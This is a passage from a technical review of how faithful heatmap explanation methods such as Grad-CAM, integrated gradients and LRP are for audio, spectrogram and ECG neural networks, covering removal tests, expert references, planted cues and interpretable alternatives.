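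For one recording, the researchers replaced the 10% of the picture that Grad-CAM scored highest with typical values for each frequency from the training data. The probability of the predicted class fell from 0.936 to 0.580. Replacing the lowest-scoring 10% lowered it only to 0.900. They also randomised the network's last layers, after which the map for one recording had a correlation of 0.09 with the original. They then compared the maps of ten separately trained networks for five recordings and found an average correlation of 0.81.

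The first result is encouraging, but it comes from a single recording, and Ahmad and colleagues call the evidence illustrative. It also lacks a comparison with 10% of the picture chosen at random. Grad-CAM sets all negative scores to zero, so the lowest-scoring areas may contain nothing the network responds to, which makes them a weak baseline.

It is worth testing more recordings because the network's last feature maps lead into a fully connected layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging can highlight places that the network ignores. In the pipe examples, the maps were generally brightest in the first 0.4 seconds, which has no obvious explanation if the leak is steady. A useful extra test would be to shift the recording in time and check whether the bright area moves with it.

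### When experts provide the reference

Some studies compare heatmaps with what experts consider relevant instead of with the network's behavior, which tests plausibility and localisation. A mismatch can mean that the heatmap is wrong, that the network uses something the experts didn't mark, or that the annotation is incomplete. Removal tests don't depend on expert opinion. A mismatch in a removal test means that the heatmap is wrong about the network, that it measures something other than the effect of removal, or that the removal itself disturbed the network.

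*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on recordings of a wood planer, a machine that smooths boards. The network learns to reproduce spectrograms of normal operation, and the anomaly score is its average squared error. The heatmaps show which parts of the spectrogram contribute to this error. Experts marked the anomalous seconds in 46 recordings: 34 of uneven or thick boards, ten of stuck boards and two of broken ones. The set excludes recordings in which the anomaly was unclear.

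For the comparison with experts, Elrashid and colleagues added up each heatmap over all frequencies and checked whether its peaks fell within the marked seconds. They scored this with

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts marked seconds that contain a peak, FP unmarked seconds with a peak, and FN marked seconds without one. The highest score was 0.63, for the gradient map of a network that had learned to fill in hidden patches of spectrograms. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the best was 0.55.

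For the removal test, they replaced the highlighted parts with the network's own reconstruction, which should resemble normal operation. If E is the original error and E′ is the error after the replacement, the score is

max(1 − E′/E, 0)

Different methods did best on the two tests. The gradient map and SmoothGrad were good at finding the marked seconds, while integrated gradients was less precise but more faithful to what the network used. Grad-CAM was the worst overall. An engineer who wants to know when the planer jammed might therefore choose the gradient map or SmoothGrad, while one who wants to know what raised the alarm might choose integrated gradients.

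The most faithful map was the plain error map, which shows the reconstruction error at each pixel and uses no gradients. Like occlusion in the machine-sound study, it had an advantage, because the test removes the pixels with the largest errors and then measures the error. In one version of the removal test, Elrashid and colleagues replaced only seconds that the experts had marked. That version can't penalise a heatmap for missing evidence outside those seconds, so it also partly tests agreement with the experts.

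### ECG heatmaps and clinical guidelines

For heart signals, medical guidelines can take the place of annotations. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, trained four networks on 12-lead ECG waveforms, one for each of four conditions. Cardiologists helped define where in the heartbeat the guidelines tell doctors to look:

- **AV block**, slow conduction from the upper to the lower chambers: the PR interval, a mostly flat stretch before the main spike.
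- **Ischaemia**, poor blood supply to the heart muscle: the ST segment, a low stretch after the spike.
- **Right and left bundle branch block**, delayed conduction within the lower chambers: the spike itself, called the QRS complex.

Gumpfer and colleagues measured how much of each heatmap's positive score fell in the right region, its coverage C. They compared it with the coverage R of a random map:

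Normalised coverage = (C − R) / (100 − R)

A score of 100% means that everything is in the guideline region, 0% is chance, and a negative score means that the heatmap avoids the region. They tested 13 methods, not including Grad-CAM, on correctly detected cases. The results include these, along with each map's average rank correlation with the height of the ECG:

| Map | AV block | Ischaemia | Right block | Left block | Correlation with height |
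|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.0% | −2.9% | 12.3% | 27.8% | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% | 0.69 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% | 0.67 |
| LRP with SIGN | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients does very well on the two conditions that affect the spike but worse than chance on the other two, so a test on only the first two would overrate it. This is largely because a flat segment lies close to the baseline of zero volts and therefore gets almost no credit, whether or not the network uses it. A doctor who saw a bright spike and a dark ST segment could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the ST segment.

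SIGN reduces the problem by multiplying by the sign of the voltage instead of the voltage. It gave the best result for ischaemia, where LRP put 63.8% of its score in the ST segment with SIGN and 4.6% without it. Gumpfer and colleagues argue that the network can't explain the difference, because it was the same each time. They are right, but the map closer to the guidelines isn't necessarily more faithful. The two methods may also measure different things, as the gradient map and occlusion do.

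The guidelines are an imperfect reference for a network. The PR interval ends where the spike begins, so a network that measures the interval's length has to detect the start of the spike, at the edge of the marked region. Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. They avoided removal tests because an altered ECG may be unlike any real one.

### Is a spectrogram with a missing band a fair test?

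The same objection applies to spectrograms. No recording in the training data has a completely empty band from 1,600 to 3,200 Hz, so Sarpong and Commey describe the network's output for such an input as extrapolation. If the class score falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or just that the input is unlike the training data. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that this unfamiliarity can account for all of a heatmap's apparent faithfulness.

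The objection is especially serious for anomaly detectors, because they are built to react to unusual input. Emptying a band of a healthy recording can raise the anomaly score, and emptying a loud band changes the spectrogram most. A test that counts any change in the score as importance, as the machine-sound study does, will therefore tend to favor heatmaps that mark loud bands.

Classifiers can be oversensitive too. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, searched for the frequencies that audio classifiers' decisions depend on. Changing one frequency out of 240,000 changed the predicted class 58% of the time, and the change could be practically inaudible. The classifiers depend on these frequencies in a strict sense, but a large effect may show only that the recording was close to the boundary between two classes.

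Another weakness of insertion is that it starts from an empty input. In tests on photographs, Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the picture was still very unlike a real photograph. For most of the fillings they tried, the network gave a class high confidence even when the picture contained only filling. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also reports that all-black pictures can produce high confidence.

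Deletion results depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. When Picard and colleagues changed the replacement, the ranking of more than 15 methods changed. The shape of the removed area could also matter. Integrated gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels and Grad-CAM solid patches, and removing scattered pixels may confuse a network more than removing one large patch. This could explain part of the low deletion score of integrated gradients on ESC-50. A simple check is to remove equally scattered random pixels and see whether the output falls just as fast. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests on photographs often distinguish poorly between real heatmaps and random ones.

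#### Filling the gap realistically

One response is to replace the removed sound with something plausible, such as typical values for each frequency, as in the pipe study, or the network's reconstruction, as in the planer study. A more ambitious option is to use a generative model to fill the gap with realistic sound. Sarpong and Commey regard this as the principled solution but note that the generative model then needs validation too.

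A realistic filling can also defeat the purpose of the test by putting back the evidence that was removed. If a generative model has the other overtones of a note as input, it may restore the missing one, and the class score then stays the same even if the network needed that overtone. Picard and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on photographs, where the fillings that kept pictures realistic removed less information. The generative filling they tried did not solve the problem.

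For signals, it may work better to fill the masked region with data from a recording of another class. For example, to test whether a network uses the ST segment, a researcher could replace it with one from a healthy heartbeat, matched to the surrounding signal at both ends. The result would look like a plausible ECG without the evidence for ischaemia.

#### Retraining the network

Researchers can also remove the same band from all the recordings, train a new network on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. The new network has learned from recordings with an empty band, so its errors can't come from the gap being unfamiliar.

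However, retraining measures whether the remaining sound contains enough information for some network to do the task, whereas the original test measures what this particular network uses. Suppose two bands are equally informative and network A relies almost entirely on the low one. Silencing the low band lowers A's score a lot, so a faithful heatmap of A marks that band. But a new network trained without the low band learns to use the high one and is just as accurate, so A's faithful heatmap would look wrong by the retraining test.

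Buck and colleagues' results show that a network can improve when it is retrained without part of the spectrogram. They report the chance that a faulty recording gets a higher anomaly score than a healthy one. On half of the machine types, it was 73.5% with the full spectrogram, 63.0% after training and testing without the lowest band, and 76.8% without the highest. On the other half, removing the highest band lowered the result from 72% to 69.0%. The highest band evidently made detection worse on the first half. But a network can use a band that makes its results worse, and a faithful heatmap should then mark that band so that an engineer can find the problem.

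It isn't entirely clear what their correlations measure, because the overview of their method says they retrained the network for each missing band, while the detailed description mentions only masking the input.

A compromise is to hide random parts of the input throughout training, so that a single network learns to handle gaps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this option but warns that it may make the test less faithful to cause and effect. The explanation also applies only to the network trained this way, so it is of little use for a fault detector already installed in a factory.

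#### Planting a cue in a known place

The last approach is to create data in which the researcher knows where the evidence is. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to recordings of happy speech but not to recordings of other emotions. Training on the altered recordings raised the network's area under the ROC curve for recognising "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the coughs caused this improvement, a faithful heatmap should usually mark them.

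Bolaños and colleagues also built sequences of ten drum hits and trained a network to count the kick drums, which it did with 97% accuracy. They compared explanation methods by removing the highest-scoring segments and by checking whether high scores fell on the kicks. SHAP ranked best on the removal test but worst on location. They tested methods that hide parts of the sound, not gradient heatmaps, but the contradiction is a reason to be cautious about any ranking based only on a removal test.

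Even when the signal's location is known, the network may not use all of that signal, or may use something else. Every drum sequence had exactly ten hits, so a network could in principle count the other drums and subtract that number from ten. An explanation that marked the other drums would then be right. The network probably didn't rely mainly on this strategy, because the best method matched the first quarter-second of the kicks almost perfectly. In the simulated-EEG study, the network may have used only part of the added signal.

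Bolaños and colleagues also criticise removal tests for rewarding heatmaps that mark "suppressor" features. Suppose a network subtracts the room's hum from the other bands to isolate the sound of the bearing. The hum contains no information about the fault, yet removing it changes the output. The objection is a good one if the heatmap is meant to show where the signs of the fault are, but marking the hum is correct if the heatmap is meant to show what the network uses.

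*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) also uses planted sounds, but it silences everything outside the highlighted moments and has six audio-language models describe what is left. A person can then look for a sound that recurs in one class.

The most direct way to test gradient heatmaps on spectrograms is to plant a cue, confirm that the network uses it, and then check whether the heatmap highlights it. For the bearing detector, a researcher could add a faint tone at 5,000 Hz to half of the "worn" recordings and retrain the network. If removing the tone from a test recording lowers the class score, the network has learned to use it. The removal is realistic because the original recording never contained the tone. The tone should be no louder than real signs of wear, because a heatmap that favours loud sounds would highlight a loud tone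 whatever the network had learned.

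## Does a highlighted region say why the network decided?

A faithful heatmap can show which part of a spectrogram the network uses without showing how the network uses it. If the heatmap correctly marks the 5,000 Hz tone that a researcher planted in the "worn" recordings, an engineer knows that the network uses the tone, but not whether the network responds to the tone's loudness or to how the tone compares with the rest of the sound.

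### Where the network looks and what it does there

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. For a photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so the heatmap explains the label "husky" no better than it explains "flute". Rudin also objects to papers that show heatmaps only for the correct class, because readers then don't see that the maps for wrong classes look similar.

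The husky example mixes two problems. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the two maps may look alike because the method is unfaithful. The argument is more interesting if it also holds for a faithful map.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give an example of how one highlighted location can be compatible with several reasons. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs. The heatmap marked the area around the eyes for a small child, a young adult and a person over 60. After examining which filters mattered, they concluded that the network had used large irises for the child, the visible white of the eye for the young adult, and wrinkles for the older person. They call the location the "where" and the feature the "what". The descriptions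 of the features are their own interpretation of example pictures.

### Three networks with the same heatmap

The problem remains even if the software computes the heatmap perfectly. Suppose that one network multiplies the energies of two bands and another averages them. At (1, 1), both give a score of 1. Integrated gradients from silence follows the path (α, α). The gradient of the product there is (α, α), which averages (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient of the average is (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. The network with a ceiling, min(1, x₁ + x₂), also has the heatmap (0.5, 0.5):

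| Class score | Integrated gradients | Score with both bands | Score without band one | Score without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The product needs both bands, the average adds their evidence, and the network with a ceiling needs only one band. An engineer about to install a cheaper microphone that misses one band would want to know which rule the detector follows, but can't learn this from the heatmap.

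Occlusion does distinguish the three networks, with maps of (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). But if the software scales each map so that its highest score is 1, the first two look the same again.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term. For any such method, infinitely many pairs of networks have the same heatmap but respond completely differently when a feature changes.

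Suppose that a network's input is a single frequency band with energy x, and its score is x(2 − x), which is highest at x = 1. At x = 2 the score is 0, the same as for silence, so integrated gradients with silence as the baseline gives the band an attribution of 0. Yet halving the band's energy would raise the score to 1. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't mean that the band has no effect on the score.

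Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the network, such a heatmap predicts the effect of changing the input no more reliably than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and heatmaps may be more reliable for real networks than for the ones in the proof. But the researchers also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network many times on suitably changed inputs.

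Another option is to measure how features work together. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to its own scores, which shows how much one feature affects another's importance. For two different features, the interaction is

Γ₁₂ = (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²S/∂x₁∂x₂ dα dβ

with the second derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). For the product, this derivative is 1 and the interaction is 0.25. For the average, both are 0. The network with a ceiling has a corner where the derivative doesn't exist, and Janizek and colleagues deal with such corners by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation. With the corner slightly rounded, the interaction is about −0.17. So the sign separates the three rules: positive if the bands need each other, zero if they simply add up, and negative if one can stand in for the other.

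This is much closer to a reason than a heatmap is, but a spectrogram has too many pairs of pixels to examine one by one. Ten seconds of Buck and colleagues' machine sounds give a spectrogram of about 240,000 pixels, which form 29 billion pairs. A researcher would first have to group the pixels into bands or sounds, and the result would still describe only two groups at a time.

### How much does a position on a spectrogram reveal?

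The argument is weaker for spectrograms than for photographs, because each position on a spectrogram corresponds to a specific time and frequency, while a position in a photograph gives no information about what is there. If a heatmap marks 100 Hz throughout a recording, an engineer who knows the workshop will recognise the hum. The engineer can then reject a fault detector that relies on the hum without knowing what the detector does with it. Rudin accepts a limited version of this, writing that saliency maps can help determine which part of an image a classifier leaves out.

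Some evidence suggests that highlighted locations can expose a network's reliance on a bad cue in sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* trained networks on clips in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five networks did significantly worse when the other sound was missing. Accuracy, averaged over the target sound and everything else, fell from 94% to 87% for applause and from 85% to 58% for liquid sounds, which had been paired with women's speech. For three of these four networks, automatic descriptions of the most important moments named the unwanted sound. For the fourth, which had learned to use wind to recognise birds, they mentioned only a "continuous sound". The method found these moments by hiding parts of the recording, not with gradients, and people or models still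 had to listen to them to identify the sounds.

However, people can struggle to spot a bad cue even when its location should make it obvious. Achtibat and colleagues trained one photograph classifier to rely on a black border around the picture and another not to. They then showed people explanations and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. With integrated gradients, people were right 54% of the time when the border had an effect and 50% when it didn't, hardly better than guessing. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%. People who saw integrated gradients were also the most confident. This is a serious problem for the defence, although a border only a few pixels wide may be harder to see on a heatmap than a broad band of noise.

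#### Heart murmurs

The defence is at its strongest when a sound's position defines its class. A systolic murmur comes between the first and second heart sounds, and a diastolic murmur comes after the second. Alrabie and Barnawi (2025), in *Are Artificial Intelligence Models Listening Like Cardiologists?*, trained networks to recognise both kinds of murmur, their combination and normal heartbeats from mel-spectrograms. Specialists had marked the phases of every heartbeat. For ten correctly classified heartbeats per class, the researchers drew a box around the area highlighted by Grad-CAM and compared it with the marked phase:

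Overlap = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by either

Alrabie and Barnawi's most accurate network classified 97.3% of heartbeats correctly and had an average overlap of 82.0%. Another reached an overlap of 94.5%. They take a low overlap as a warning that a network may be right for the wrong reason.

That is reasonable for murmurs, but less so for normal heartbeats, where the reference boxes contain the two heart sounds, which hearts with murmurs usually make too. The quiet between these sounds distinguishes a normal heartbeat, so a network that checks for quiet would be using good evidence, but its heatmap would overlap poorly with the boxes.

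#### One region, several possible reasons

Even a precise location leaves open which property of the sound matters. Suppose that a heatmap marks the band around 3,000 Hz in a recording of a machine, and that this band contains regular clicks. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts that a different change to the recording will affect the class score:

| What the network may use | Change that should affect the score | What stays roughly the same |
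|---|---|---|
| The band's energy | Make the whole recording quieter | Rhythm and balance between bands |
| The silence between clicks | Fill the pauses with faint noise | Total energy and timing of the clicks |
| The rhythm of the clicks | Move the clicks to irregular times | Total energy and total length of the pauses |
| The band's loudness compared with 1,000 Hz | Make the 1,000 Hz band louder | Everything in the 3,000 Hz band |

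A coarse Grad-CAM map could look the same in all four cases, because one of its cells can cover both the clicks and the pauses. Removing the whole band wouldn't distinguish between the explanations either, since it destroys all four properties at once. The engineer can use the highlighted position to choose which part of the sound to experiment on, but needs the experiments to find out which of the properties the network used.

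### Changing one property of a vibration signal

The best example of such an experiment on spectrograms is in *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* by Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021), who trained two networks on a widely used set of vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University. The networks had to distinguish healthy bearings from 11 combinations of fault size and location, and classified 94.8% and 96.9% of test recordings correctly.

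A damaged bearing produces a pulse whenever a rolling element passes over the damage, and engineers traditionally diagnose the fault from how often the pulses repeat. Each half-second spectrogram contained more than ten pulses. Grad-CAM, however, highlighted horizontal stripes at the frequencies where the test rig vibrates most strongly (its resonances). The stripes alone did not show what the networks used, because the pulses also make the rig vibrate at these frequencies, and a network could have been measuring how often the pulses repeat within a stripe.

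Liefstingh and colleagues tested this with two transformations:

- They replaced every row of the spectrogram with its average over time, which removes the rhythm but keeps the average energy at each frequency.
- They scaled every row to the same total energy, which removes the differences between frequencies but keeps the rhythm.

Removing the rhythm barely affected performance, while equalising the frequencies drastically reduced it. The results were similar for both networks and for a second set of recordings from a different machine. Liefstingh and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned average frequency profiles specific to each test rig instead of general signs of a damaged bearing.

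The first transformation provides the stronger evidence. Both transformations produce spectrograms unlike any in the training data, which alone might explain why performance fell after the second but not why it stayed high after the first. If the networks had needed the rhythm, they should have failed without it. This result also doesn't depend on Grad-CAM being faithful, which matters because in both networks the last feature maps lead into fully connected layers.

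Two other observations support this conclusion. One network confidently classified a spectrogram of random noise as a particular fault in the outer ring. When the researchers grouped the Grad-CAM maps for a given fault by pattern, the groups corresponded to where the sensor was mounted.

The study doesn't show which features of the frequency profile separate one fault from another. Liefstingh and colleagues acknowledge that damage can change how a machine resonates, so the profiles may still be meaningful. They infer that the networks would fail on other machines, but they didn't train a network on one machine and test it on the other, which would have been the most direct check.

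### Maps that people can listen to

Some methods turn the highlighted region back into sound, which also helps people who can't read a spectrogram. L-MAC, the method proposed by Paissan and colleagues, does this for networks that take mel-spectrograms. A mel-spectrogram can't be converted back exactly, because it merges neighbouring frequencies and has no phase. L-MAC therefore applies its mask M to the ordinary magnitude spectrogram X, borrows the phase φ of the original recording, and reverses the Fourier transform:

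sound = inverse transform of (M · X · e^(iφ))

Paissan and colleagues trained the network that produces the mask to keep as little of the spectrogram as possible, while leaving the classifier confident of its original answer when it receives the kept part and unsure when it receives only the rest. On recordings with added white noise, L-MAC kept about 6% of the spectrogram, and the classifier gave the same answer from that alone 86% of the time. Grad-CAM kept the equivalent of 18% and preserved the answer 51% of the time. L-MAC has an advantage here because it was trained for almost exactly this test, but it does isolate a small part of the sound that is enough for the classifier.

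Fifteen listeners rated the results from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the named class, while also paying attention to sound quality. On five random mixtures of two sounds, versions of L-MAC scored between 64 and 67, compared with 51 for an earlier listenable method. The listeners knew the predicted class, so the ratings measure how plausible the explanations were. An optional training step makes the output sound more like the original recording. It raised the ratings but made the masks less faithful. With the strongest version of this step, the share of recordings for which the kept part made the classifier more confident fell from 36% to 23%.

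People can identify what is in a highlighted region much faster by listening to it than by looking at it, but they still can't tell which property of the sound mattered. Someone who hears a dog bark doesn't know whether the classifier used the pitch, the sudden start or the number of barks, and will naturally assume that it recognised the dog the same way they did.

### Maps grouped by speech sound

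For speech, researchers can label the highlighted moments. In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024), Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues trained two networks to tell real speech from artificial speech, one for speech generated by Tacotron2 and one for FastSpeech2. Both were almost 100% accurate, but their heatmaps were hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance what makes a generated voice detectable. When the researchers instead trained a network to detect a burst of noise they had added, the heatmap clearly marked the burst.

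Their method uses a speech recogniser to divide the recording into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, such as the "s" in "see". It combines the heatmap scores within each phoneme and keeps the phonemes that score highest, across all frequencies. The researchers then removed these phonemes and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For integrated gradients, the results were:

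| Speech generator | Ordinary heatmap | Grouped by phoneme | Random phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron2 | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| FastSpeech2 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Grouping pixels into phonemes improves the results greatly, but removing random phonemes produces much of the same improvement, especially for FastSpeech2. Much of the gain therefore comes from removing complete sounds instead of scattered pixels. With the plain gradient map on Tacotron2, the chosen phonemes did worse than random ones, at 0.015. Gupta and colleagues also chose different settings for each generator based on which gave more faithful maps, which somewhat favors the maps in the comparison with random phonemes.

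Over the whole test set, fricatives, which are hissing sounds like "s", ranked high for both generators. The researchers say this fits their experience that speech generators often produce fricatives poorly. "The network relies on the fricatives" is more useful than "the network relies on these pixels", and people can test it by replacing the fricatives in a generated recording with real ones. But it doesn't identify what is wrong with a generated "s". The hiss could have the wrong mix of frequencies or last too long, and the method discards frequency information that might help to show which. The recogniser also gets about a quarter of phonemes wrong, so some of the phoneme labels may be incorrect.

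### Finding out what a filter detects

The methods so far describe the input. Achtibat and colleagues try to describe what the network has recognised in it, using an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. In the original method, if neuron j has received a share Rⱼ of the class score from the layers above, each input i to this neuron gets a part in proportion to its contribution zᵢⱼ to the neuron's total zⱼ:

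Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Concept relevance propagation does the same but, at a chosen layer, sets the shares of all filters except one to zero. This produces a heatmap for that filter alone, and the sum of its scores is the filter's contribution to the prediction. To find out what the filter detects, the software collects the inputs for which the filter contributed most, and a person looks for what they have in common.

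In the test with the black border, people who saw these explanations were right 89% of the time when the border had an effect and 73% when it didn't, better than with any of the four heatmap methods. But they rated these explanations the least clear, probably because there was more to take in.

Achtibat and colleagues applied the method to one kind of signal, single heartbeats from the ECGs of 47 people. Their network takes the waveform as input rather than an image of it. For one kind of extra heartbeat, the most important filter detected a high peak followed by a dip, which matches a known sign of the condition. However, this filter carried only 4.4% of the total relevance, so the peak and dip are a correct explanation of only a small part of the decision.

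Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, automate the naming step. They tag three-second music clips with words such as "soft", "bright" or "melodic", and search for combinations of tags that fit the clips to which a neuron responds strongly. They then test each description on other clips, and accept it if at least half of the clips that fit it also activate the neuron strongly. Descriptions for several neurons passed this test. The names are useful for describing what activates a neuron, but they don't show whether the neuron affected a particular prediction. The networks' input includes 57 numerical measurements of each clip, such as tempo and average energy, and the tags describe these quantities, so it may be harder to find equally clear names in a network that takes spectrograms.

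### Replacing the heatmap with readable features

Rudin's solution is to build models that people can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured what is lost when ECG models are built this way. They reduced each recording to one typical heartbeat and used more than three million ECGs to train an autoencoder, a network that compressed each heartbeat into 80 numbers and then rebuilt it from them. Changing one of the numbers and rebuilding the heartbeat shows what that number represents, such as the height of a spike or the length of an interval.

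They then predicted a person's age, their sex, and whether they would die within five years. Each row below has a simpler input or an easier model to interpret than the row above, except that the third and fourth use much the same information in different forms. For sex and death, the numbers are areas under the ROC curve, so higher is better:

| Model | Average error in age | Sex | Death within five years |
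|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, ten-second ECG | 7.50 years | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Large network, one typical heartbeat | 7.60 years | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Large network, rebuilt heartbeat | 8.33 years | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small network, 80 features | 8.38 years | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum of the 80 features | 10.04 years | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 10.76 years | 0.81 | 0.72 |

SCAN, the most explainable model, predicts age from the heartbeat and also shows how a typical heartbeat changes with age. These changes include a longer PR interval and a lower spike, which cardiologists already associate with ageing. This tells a doctor, in familiar terms, what about the heartbeat changes with age, which a bright patch over the spike would not do.

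On all three tasks, the largest single loss came from replacing the small network with a weighted sum. Both models use the same 80 features, so the loss comes from how each combines them. The small network evidently uses combinations that a weighted sum can't express. As with the product and the average of two bands, knowing which features matter is not enough to know the rule that combines them, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues still count the small network as a black box.

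The readable models leave other things unexplained. Reducing the recording to one heartbeat discards the rhythm, and the autoencoder loses faint details that the large network could use. These details may be signs of disease or muscle noise that happens to accompany it. A single feature may also mix several changes in the heartbeat. Because age and the risk of death are related, a model that seems to detect signs of approaching death may partly be detecting age. SCAN explains only its own predictions, so it can't show why the large network made a different one.

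Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The ECG results don't contradict this, because they cover only one family of interpretable models and three tasks, and Rudin's claim is firmest for tables of meaningful features, not raw signals. But they show that an interpretable model can be substantially less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. A hospital that wanted to use the large network to predict deaths could cite the gap between 0.87 and 0.76, but that wouldn't meet Rudin's standard, because another interpretable design, perhaps one that kept the rhythm, might close much of the gap.
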